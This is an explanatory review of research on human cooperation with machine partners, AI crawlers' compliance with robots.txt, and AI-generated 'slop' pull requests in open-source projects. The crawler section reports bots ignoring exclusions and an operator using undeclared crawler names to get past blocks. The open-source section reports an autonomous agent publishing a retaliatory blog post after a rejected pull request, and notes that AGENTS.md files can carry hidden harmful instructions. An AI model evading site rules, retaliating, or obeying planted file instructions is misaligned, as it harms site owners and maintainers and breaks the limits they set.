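*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in cooperation between human and artificial partners in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but less cooperation with artificial partners in repeated ones. These results do not support the explanation that people exploit a machine when they meet it once but cooperate when they have to live with the consequences.

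Playing in a group is not enough to remove the difference. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), 1,988 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Every player was human, but the researchers told some participants that their three partners were machines, so the results could not be due to machines playing differently from people. Participants had 20 units per round and contributed 2.4–4.0 units less if they believed their partners were machines. The data from the experiment with three people and one bot clearly rule out a proportionally equal gap, which would have been 12–20 tokens.

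However, Makovi and colleagues found no such gap when participants believed that only one or two of their partners were machines. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the results of Mutzner and colleagues, whose groups also contained other people.

The presence of other people might matter because of how the payoffs work. A responder in the Trust game can take from a machine without affecting anyone else, but a player in a public goods game cannot withhold a contribution from the bot alone. In a group of one bot and three people, each token that a person contributes gives the other two people 0.75 tokens together. Someone who feels no obligation to the bot still has as much reason to contribute for the sake of those two people. If all three partners are machines, no other person benefits from the contribution.

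Mutzner and colleagues offer another explanation, that participants could not tell what the AI had contributed because they saw only the total. Participants in the main comparison by Makovi and colleagues also saw only a total, but if all three partners are supposedly machines, participants can learn from the total how machines behave. Neither study tested a mixed group in which everyone could see each member's contribution. Such a test would help show whether people contribute for one another's sake or cannot single out the machine.

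How people treat a machine may also depend on whether a person receives its earnings. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* notes that some experiments pay the machine's earnings to a person, while others pay nobody or leave this unspecified. In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* found that participants treated machines considerably more generously, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the machine's earnings.

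In the experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, however, participants exploited artificial agents more even when the agents acted for a person. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decision.

Differences between samples may also contribute. Only 35 of the 236 participants in the mixed-group experiment were American, while Makovi and colleagues recruited only in the United States. The Japanese results suggest that people's willingness to exploit machines varies by country.

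### Whether people punish machines, and whether it works

Makovi and colleagues also let participants in some groups reward or punish other players. A punishment cost the punisher 4 units and took 12 from its target, the same amount a player gained by contributing nothing instead of everything. Participants used about 4% of their opportunities to punish supposed machines and 2% of those to punish people. They were much less willing to reward machines, using 47% of their opportunities, compared with 73% for people.

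People may therefore be at least as willing to punish a machine as a person. Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people hold machines responsible for wrongdoing and punish them, but feel less satisfied afterwards that justice has been done than after punishing a person. If people pay to punish partly for that satisfaction, they may be more inclined to leave the punishment of machines to others.

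The option to punish raised contributions about equally among participants who thought their partners were machines and those who knew they were people, so the gap between the two groups remained. The gap was an estimated 1.0 to 4.2 units with punishment alone, and shrank to between −1.5 and 2.3 units when participants could both reward and punish. These ranges overlap, so the claim that combining reward and punishment eliminates the gap is uncertain.

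The researchers suggest that people who thought their partners were machines tended to lower their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, to see whether the rewards would continue. They seem to have stopped when they also risked punishment. The researchers formed this explanation after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

The supposed machines were people who could lose money, so these results show how punishment affects people, but not whether a fine changes a machine's behaviour. A fine can work without feeling unpleasant, but it has to affect the agent's next choice. Reinforcement-learning agents learned to avoid punishment in the berry experiments, while some language models in the purchasing test complied less once they knew the size of the fine. A scripted free-rider or an agent ordered to keep every token ignores fines, so only its operator can respond to them.

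People seem willing to hold a person responsible when an AI is involved. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) found that people punished selfish decision-makers equally whether the advice they had followed came from an AI or a person. But someone who follows advice makes the final decision, while an operator may not know what an autonomous agent is doing.

### Whether one free-riding bot lowers people's contributions

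A free-riding bot reduces what people earn even if they do not change their behaviour. In the game with 100 tokens and a multiplier of 1.5, if the three people each contribute the typical 41 tokens and the bot contributes nothing, each person ends the round with 105 tokens and the bot with 146. If the bot contributes all its tokens instead, each person ends with 143 and the bot with 84.

The estimate of +1.1 tokens in the first table holds fixed what the other players contributed in the round before, so it leaves out the most likely way for the bot's free-riding to discourage people. Replacing an always-contributing bot with a free-riding one lowers the average contribution of a participant's three groupmates by 33 tokens. The researchers estimated that participants gave 0.14 tokens less for each token this average fell, so they would contribute about 5 tokens less in the next round.

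The unadjusted averages include this effect, and the average for groups with the free-riding bot was in the middle of a narrow range. One such bot evidently did not make cooperation collapse over ten rounds. But with fewer than 30 groups for each strategy, the experiment could easily have missed a decline of about 5 tokens.

The evidence is stronger that uncooperative bots affect how people treat others later. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 4,171 people, telling them whether their partner was a bot or a person. Participants cooperated less with bots, and afterwards also cooperated less with a new human partner. Uncooperative bots reduced this later cooperation, while bots that copied their partner's previous move increased it.

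The prisoner's dilemma that followed the mixed-group game showed no such spillover from the AI label. Participants had played the group game for ten rounds with two other people as well as the bot, which may have weakened the bot's influence. *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025) found that working with a chatbot reduced people's later generosity, but only among participants who identified as female. Because the effect appeared in only one subgroup, it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

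Bots can improve cooperation without contributing anything themselves. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) found that even a single bot could do this by changing who was connected to whom, including when people knew it was a bot. Adding agents that usually cooperate is less reliable. According to *The art of compensation* (2022), six-member groups with three AI agents were no better at avoiding a shared loss than all-human groups, although those agents had succeeded in earlier trials.

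### What scripted bots cannot show

A scripted free-rider contributes nothing from the first round and never responds to complaints. A learning agent that saw only the group's total might learn to contribute at first and then gradually stop, or to always give slightly less than the others. Neither pattern would stand out in the total. An agent that can write could also make excuses, promise to do better or blame another member. Experiments with scripted bots therefore cannot show how well people would detect or resist such an agent.

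They also cannot show whether an agent could get people to cooperate by adapting to them. The learning algorithm in *Cooperating with Machines* (2017) established cooperation with people in repeated two-player games. But according to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a 2019 experiment found that a cooperative bot became less effective at getting participants to cooperate when they learned that it was a bot.

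Communication may help overcome this. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60–80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation with a partner that did the same, whether the partner was an AI or a person. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos had 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 during repeated prisoner's dilemmas and also found high cooperation.

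People can also learn which machines to trust. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) let 975 people choose between human partners and bots running on a language model. When the researchers disclosed which partners were bots, participants at first chose the bots less often, but came to prefer them after learning how they behaved. If partners can refuse to deal with an agent, this gives it a reason to behave well, but only if they can see which agent did what.

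## Web crawlers and coding agents in public use

Public website owners, unlike researchers running an experiment, must rely on visitors' own claims to know which of them are bots. Open-source maintainers often cannot tell whether a person read a proposed change before submitting it. Both groups now deal with large numbers of AI systems, and at first they had little more than written requests to control them.

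### Requests that crawlers can ignore

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies what it finds. Since 1994, website owners have been able to state their wishes to crawlers in a short text file, robots.txt. A simple one looks like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 30
```

In the first two lines, the site owner asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks all other bots to wait 30 seconds between pages.

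Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, because the file does not stop a server from sending pages to an excluded crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the instructions in robots.txt are norms rather than rules, because the file sets no penalty for ignoring them.

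A crawler that ignores a site's robots.txt file can free-ride on those that slow down to comply with it. A server can handle only so many requests at once, and *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) cites accounts of sites that went offline under thousands of requests from AI companies' crawlers. If all crawlers behaved this way, many sites would fail or block crawlers, but each crawler still gains by copying as much as it can before that happens.

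Many sites set no restrictions for an AI crawler to violate. Mehri and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of startup companies on 7 October 2026 and got usable responses from 569 sites. Only 102 named an AI crawler. Eighteen sites excluded at least one crawler that collects training data, and three excluded one that indexes pages for AI search. Startups generally want AI systems to find them, whereas publishers have more to protect. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites an audit of three large training datasets, which found that by April 2024 such restrictions covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

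### Three stricter files on one site

Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, logged visits to 36 of their institution's websites over 40 days in early 2025. The visitors included 130 bots that identified themselves. On one busy site, the researchers replaced the usual robots.txt with three stricter versions, each for two weeks. The versions asked bots to:

1. wait 30 seconds between pages;
2. visit only one section of the site;
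3. stay out of the site entirely.

The last two versions exempted eight bots, including Google's and Bing's. The researchers scored compliance with the requested delay by the share of gaps between visits that lasted at least 30 seconds, and compliance with the other two instructions by the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Bots may always request robots.txt, so a bot that requests only that file fully obeys the total ban.

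| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants, which fetch pages for a user | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers, which collect training data | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Fetchers, such as Facebook's link previewer | 93% | 28% | 38% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
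| Intelligence gatherers | 81% | 37% | 9% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Other | 49% | 12% | 2% |
| Average of the types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude from the averages that bots comply less with stricter requests, but two of the three AI types complied most with the strictest one, a total ban. The scores for AI assistants are identical to those of OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, so they describe only that bot. Individual scrapers also differed widely. Anthropic's ClaudeBot made no forbidden requests under either ban, GPTBot obeyed the total ban fully but the partial one only 30% of the time, and ByteDance's Bytespider ignored both almost completely.

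Bots scored high for waiting mostly because many of them visited slowly even before anyone asked them to. Only six improved by a statistically significant amount. One of the six, BrightEdge's crawler, never requested robots.txt during those two weeks, so the new file probably did not cause its improvement. The researchers compared each bot only with its own earlier behaviour on the same site, so other causes could explain the changes.

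The scores for the total ban can overstate or understate compliance. A bot that read the file before every page and then ignored it would score 50%, while one that read it once a week and stayed away would be excluded because the analysis required at least five visits under each version.

The study also reports that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt, which seems to contradict their scores of 90%, 67% and 35%. The results for three individual crawlers help explain this.

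| AI search crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |

None of the three slowed down significantly in response to the waiting request, so their high scores on it reflect how they already behaved. Amazonbot responded to both bans, and PerplexityBot responded to the partial one. Applebot, whose owner promises to respect robots.txt, did not measurably respond to the request or to either ban.

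The researchers measured checking differently, on three other sites whose robots.txt files placed only trivial restrictions on bots. They counted a bot as checking weekly only if it requested the file in every week of the study, and fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers did. This measure weights all bots equally, and a bot apparently also falls short if it made no visits in one of the weeks. The compliance scores give more weight to busy bots, so a few busy crawlers that read the file can produce a fairly high score even if most crawlers of that type seldom read it.

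### False names

The logs identify a bot only by the name it chooses to send with each request. An impostor using a compliant bot's name can make that bot appear noncompliant, and a scraper that poses as an exempt bot or an ordinary browser is not counted. Bots that gave a known name made 42% of the visits in the Duke logs. The rest came from a mixture of people and programs, which cannot be fully separated using the logs.

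Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which network each request came from. If at least 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as suspect. This flagged 18 bots, but usually for only a few visits each. For Baidu's crawler, 381 of 15,132 visits were suspect, and for Google's, 33 of 9,103. At those rates, impostors could lower a perfect score to about 97%, but they could not explain Applebot's 4%.

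The method makes some mistakes, such as flagging a network as suspect for AhrefsBot even though the network carries the name of Ahrefs, the bot's owner. The university also blocked some likely impostors before they reached the logs, so the true rate of impersonation attempts is probably higher.

Operators can also hide their own crawlers. Chowdhury describes an August 2025 report by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity was using undeclared crawler names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared crawler. PerplexityBot's scores in the Duke study cover only visits made under that name, so they exclude any undeclared visits.

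### Verified names, blocking and payment

Automated traffic has kept growing. Chowdhury reports that bots of all kinds, not just AI, made 57.5% of the page requests passing through Cloudflare's network in June 2026. Cloudflare also counts how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site, which is more relevant to free-riding.

| Company | Pages requested per visitor sent, mid-2026 |
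|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 2,000 |
| OpenAI | high hundreds |
| Perplexity | about 190 |
| Google | about 5 |

Anthropic's figure was 286,000 in January 2025. Part of the later fall came as the company split its traffic between crawlers with different purposes.

For years, sites let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. A company that takes the pages and sends almost nobody back free-rides on that bargain, even if its crawlers obey every robots.txt file. Cloudflare's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent back is only a rough guide to this. Visits from phone apps often do not show where the visitor came from, which makes AI companies look worse than they are. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers.

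Web Bot Auth lets a crawler prove its identity by signing each request with a secret key. The site checks the signature against a public key on the operator's domain, so a stranger cannot pass as GPTBot. In September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, adopted the draft. A signature shows who sent the request but not whether the stated purpose is true. It also does little to stop an operator with a bad record from registering another domain and starting again.

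Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, planned to change its default settings for newly added sites on 15 September 2026. The new defaults would block training crawlers and AI agents from pages that carry advertising unless the owner opted out. Sites can use other barriers, such as puzzles, small computing tasks or traps that serve endless fake pages. Kim and colleagues note that puzzles annoy human visitors and that AI can now solve many of them.

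Crawlers with several purposes are harder to block. Google uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products, so a site that blocks it loses most of its search visitors. Mehri and colleagues note that a separate robots.txt entry, Google-Extended, lets sites refuse some AI uses without affecting the crawl, but compliance with this entry is also voluntary.

Under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which has been in private testing since July 2025, a site can respond to a crawler with a price instead of the page. Chowdhury's proposed terms.txt would let any site do the same from its own server. Its sample file charges training crawlers 0.2 cents a page. At that price, an operator whose crawler takes 2,000 pages for each visitor it sends back would pay $4 per visitor, and one whose crawler takes five pages would pay 1 cent. Charging changes operators' incentives without anyone having to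 judge their motives, but only if the site can refuse crawlers that do not pay.

In July 2026, Cloudflare began experimenting with payments for each use of a page in an AI answer, because the number of pages a crawler fetches is a poor measure of their value. Once a crawler has a page, the site cannot see these uses in its own logs, so it has to rely on contracts and on whatever the AI company reports.

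### Reviewers' time as a shared resource

Open-source software already has a free-rider problem, because most users never pay for it. An extra user adds almost no work for a project, but each proposed change takes up a reviewer's time. In most projects, anyone can propose a change by sending a pull request, and trusted members called maintainers decide whether to accept it. AI has made pull requests much easier to write, but *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from six experts that people still have to judge them.

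Suppose a project's maintainers can review 20 pull requests a week and receive 15 useful ones. If a quarter of all requests are "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated work), the total is 20 and the maintainers just keep up. If the share rises to 31%, the total is almost 22, and the backlog grows by nearly two every week. Each sender of slop takes up only a little reviewing time, but together they make useful contributors wait longer.

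The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports on a 2026 survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, or 31% in large projects. Among maintainers, 59% reported more contributions since generative AI took off, as did 69% of those in large projects. Carter, the foundation's head of research, adds in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that burnout had become the main concern of maintainers in large projects, 64% of whom said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer.

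Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the slop figure is an estimate by 111 people rather than a count. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters, social media and partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the survey, and offered them a discount on its training courses. The sample can show what concerned maintainers experience, but overwhelmed maintainers may have been more likely than others to respond, or less likely because they were too busy.

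The contributors surveyed were probably not causing the trouble. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten said they checked AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully, while very few admitted to sending it unchecked. Some may have overstated how careful they were, but people who mass-produce pull requests are unlikely to read the foundation's newsletter, so the survey probably missed them.

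Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. After removing false matches, they counted 1,786 from 76 projects. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed near that level through July.

These figures are compatible with the survey because they give only a minimum count. Most maintainers who reject bad work have no reason to call it "slop". Two projects supplied 42% of the cases, and part of the increase may come from maintainers adopting the label. The records also depend on maintainers' judgement, and most maintainers gave no reason for their decision. The researchers' categories for the stated reasons included one for work that simply looked AI-generated.

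The records are more useful for showing who sends the requests. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, and most accounts appeared only once. The risk of a bad reputation does little to deter people who do not plan to come back. Even if GitHub, which hosts these projects, had banned every account after its first marked request, it would have prevented at most 712 of the requests, or 40%.

Individual case reports show how the burden affects people, but not how common it is. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026) describes exhausted maintainers of Godot, a program for making games. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it points to the case but does not independently confirm it.

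### Removing rewards and closing the door

The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. *Is Open Source Still Worth It in 2026?* reports that curl's leader, Daniel Stenberg, announced on 26 January 2026 that the payments would end on 31 January. The project had confirmed fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025, so maintainers examined more than 20 reports for each flaw they confirmed.

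Rewards for reporting software flaws can make bad reports profitable. If a confirmed flaw pays $1,000 and one report in twenty succeeds, each report earns $50 on average. Someone who needs a day to write a report won't bother for that amount, but someone who can produce one in minutes with AI will. Ending the reward removes the gain from careless reports, whereas a fine would have to be large enough to outweigh it. But ending the reward also means careful researchers lose their payment.

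By April 2026, Stenberg said, curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, almost all written with AI's help. The timing suggests that ending the payments helped, but the good reports also suggest that AI tools, or the people using them, had improved. One project's experience is not enough to separate the two explanations.

Projects can also limit who may submit. In early 2026, a product manager at GitHub opened a public discussion about low-quality contributions. acervoni's *The Slopocalypse* reports that GitHub was considering letting projects turn off pull requests, accept them only from trusted collaborators, or filter them with AI. According to daily.dev's *Is AI Overwhelming Open Source?*, GitHub has since introduced settings that let maintainers disable or restrict pull requests. The drawing-software project tldraw began closing all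 outside pull requests automatically. Raskin and colleagues note that Codeberg, another hosting site, has banned contributions generated by language models.

Restricting submissions to known contributors stops far more slop than banning offenders one at a time, but it also blocks every newcomer, including those who have done nothing wrong. This is a serious drawback for projects that need new members. In the Linux Foundation survey, 71% of maintainers said AI made it easier for newcomers to start contributing.

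Many projects have no written policy on AI-assisted work, and most of those that do allow it. Of the 119 people who answered the survey's question about policy, 35% said their project formally allowed such work, 10% said their project banned it, and the rest had no policy, though some were planning one. About a quarter of projects had no way of checking AI-assisted contributions, so a policy there would depend on contributors' honesty.

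### Markers that agents write themselves

Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. The Linux kernel project asks for a line in the commit message that begins "Assisted-by:" and names the tool and model. Sjors (2025) proposed a similar line for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, in *doc: add AGENTS.md*, but conceded that anyone who wanted to hide their use of AI could edit the message. In the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, only 14% of the authors had disclosed using AI.

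The Bitcoin proposal relied on the agent, not the person, to add the line. It would have put the request in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. The format's website, *AGENTS.md*, describes it as a "README for agents" and reports that over 60,000 projects use it. Projects normally use the file to explain how to build and test their software. An earlier version of systemd's *AGENTS.md* told contributors to add an instruction only after seeing an agent make the mistake it was meant to prevent.

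In 2026, two Linux projects used the file to make unreviewed work identify itself. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes both methods:

- **NetworkManager**, which manages network connections, tells agents to include the word "biblioklept", meaning a book thief, in any message they write to the project. An automated check then searches submissions for it.
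- **systemd**, which starts and manages other programs, tells agents that change its code to add a line at the top of the README file: "Remove this line to confirm you've reviewed this PR before submitting."

A person who reads the work before sending it should notice either marker. The methods do not guess whether text sounds machine-written, so they should produce very few false alarms. However, they treat careful users of AI differently.

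| What happened before submission | NetworkManager's word is present | systemd's line is present |
|---|---|---|
| An unattended agent followed the file | Yes | Yes |
| A user sent an agent's work without looking at it | Yes | Yes |
| A user reviewed the work and followed the project's instructions | Yes, unless the user rewrote the message | No |
| A user deleted the marker without reviewing the code | No | No |
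| The agent did not read or follow the file | No | No |
| A person wrote careless code without AI | No | No |

NetworkManager's word, "biblioklept", shows that an agent wrote the message, but a maintainer who sees it still has to find out whether a person checked the code. The systemd line shows that nobody completed the review step.

The markers also miss agents that don't follow the instruction. Van der Lee (2026) writes in *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* that most coding agents load AGENTS.md at the start of a session but sometimes ignore its contents. Better security could make this more common. Attackers can hide harmful instructions in the same file, so Churchill advises developers to treat files from other people's projects as untrusted. An agent that applied this advice too broadly would also skip the marker.

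An unmarked submission is therefore only somewhat more likely to be sound. If 25 of 100 submissions are unreviewed and the marker exposes 15 of them, 10 of the remaining 85, or about 12%, are unreviewed. Churchill gives no figures on how many submissions either marker has caught. The share of unreviewed submissions caught will probably fall as the trick becomes better known, since a user can tell an agent to leave the marker out.

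### The agent, its user or its operator

When an agent breaks the rules of a site or project, the fault may lie with the agent, the user who gave it the task, or the operator who runs it and decides how it works. A useful way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the violation and knew enough to do so.

The operator of a crawler that collects training data is almost always responsible for whether it follows robots.txt, because the operator decides whether the program reads the file and what it does next. An AI assistant's visit also involves a user, who asked for the page but probably never saw the site's robots.txt. The operator is still responsible for checking the file, but whether the visit is legitimate may also depend on the user, for instance on whether they pay for a subscription to the site. Chowdhury's proposal would let the agent prove that the user has a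 subscription without revealing who they are.

The name in a log sometimes identifies none of the three. "HeadlessChrome" and "Python-requests", two of the names in the Duke study, belong to free tools that anyone can use, so a site owner cannot work out from a low score for either one whom to complain to.

With coding agents, users bear more of the responsibility because they usually decide what to submit. Advice from Scientific Python, a community of scientific software developers, distinguishes people who read an AI's output and answer for it from low-cost systems that run unattended and mass-produce pull requests. No user reviews the individual submissions from an unattended system, so whoever started it is responsible for them.

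| Violation | Who could have prevented it | Response that reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler never reads robots.txt | The operator | Block or charge all of the operator's crawlers |
| A user submits code without reading it | The user | Close the request and restrict the account |
| An unattended system floods a project | The operator | Ban the operator, not just one account |
| An agent reads the marker instruction but does not follow it | The operator, by testing and correcting the agent | Report the fault to the operator |

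Maintainers often cannot tell which row applies, because a missing marker looks the same whether the agent overlooked the instruction, the user deleted the word, or the operator's software never loaded the file. The agent's session records could show which happened, but the user or operator holds them.

According to daily.dev, an autonomous agent published a blog post in retaliation after the charting project matplotlib rejected its pull request. The agent's autonomy does not settle who was responsible, because whoever let it publish without approval could have prevented the post, even if they never asked for it. If they did ask for it, the agent was following instructions, and retraining it would not address the cause.

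systemd's line makes responsibility clearer even when it fails to expose unreviewed work. A user who sends unread code without such a line has been careless, but may not have known what the project expected. A user who deletes the line without reading the code has falsely confirmed a review, and the maintainers know which account did it.
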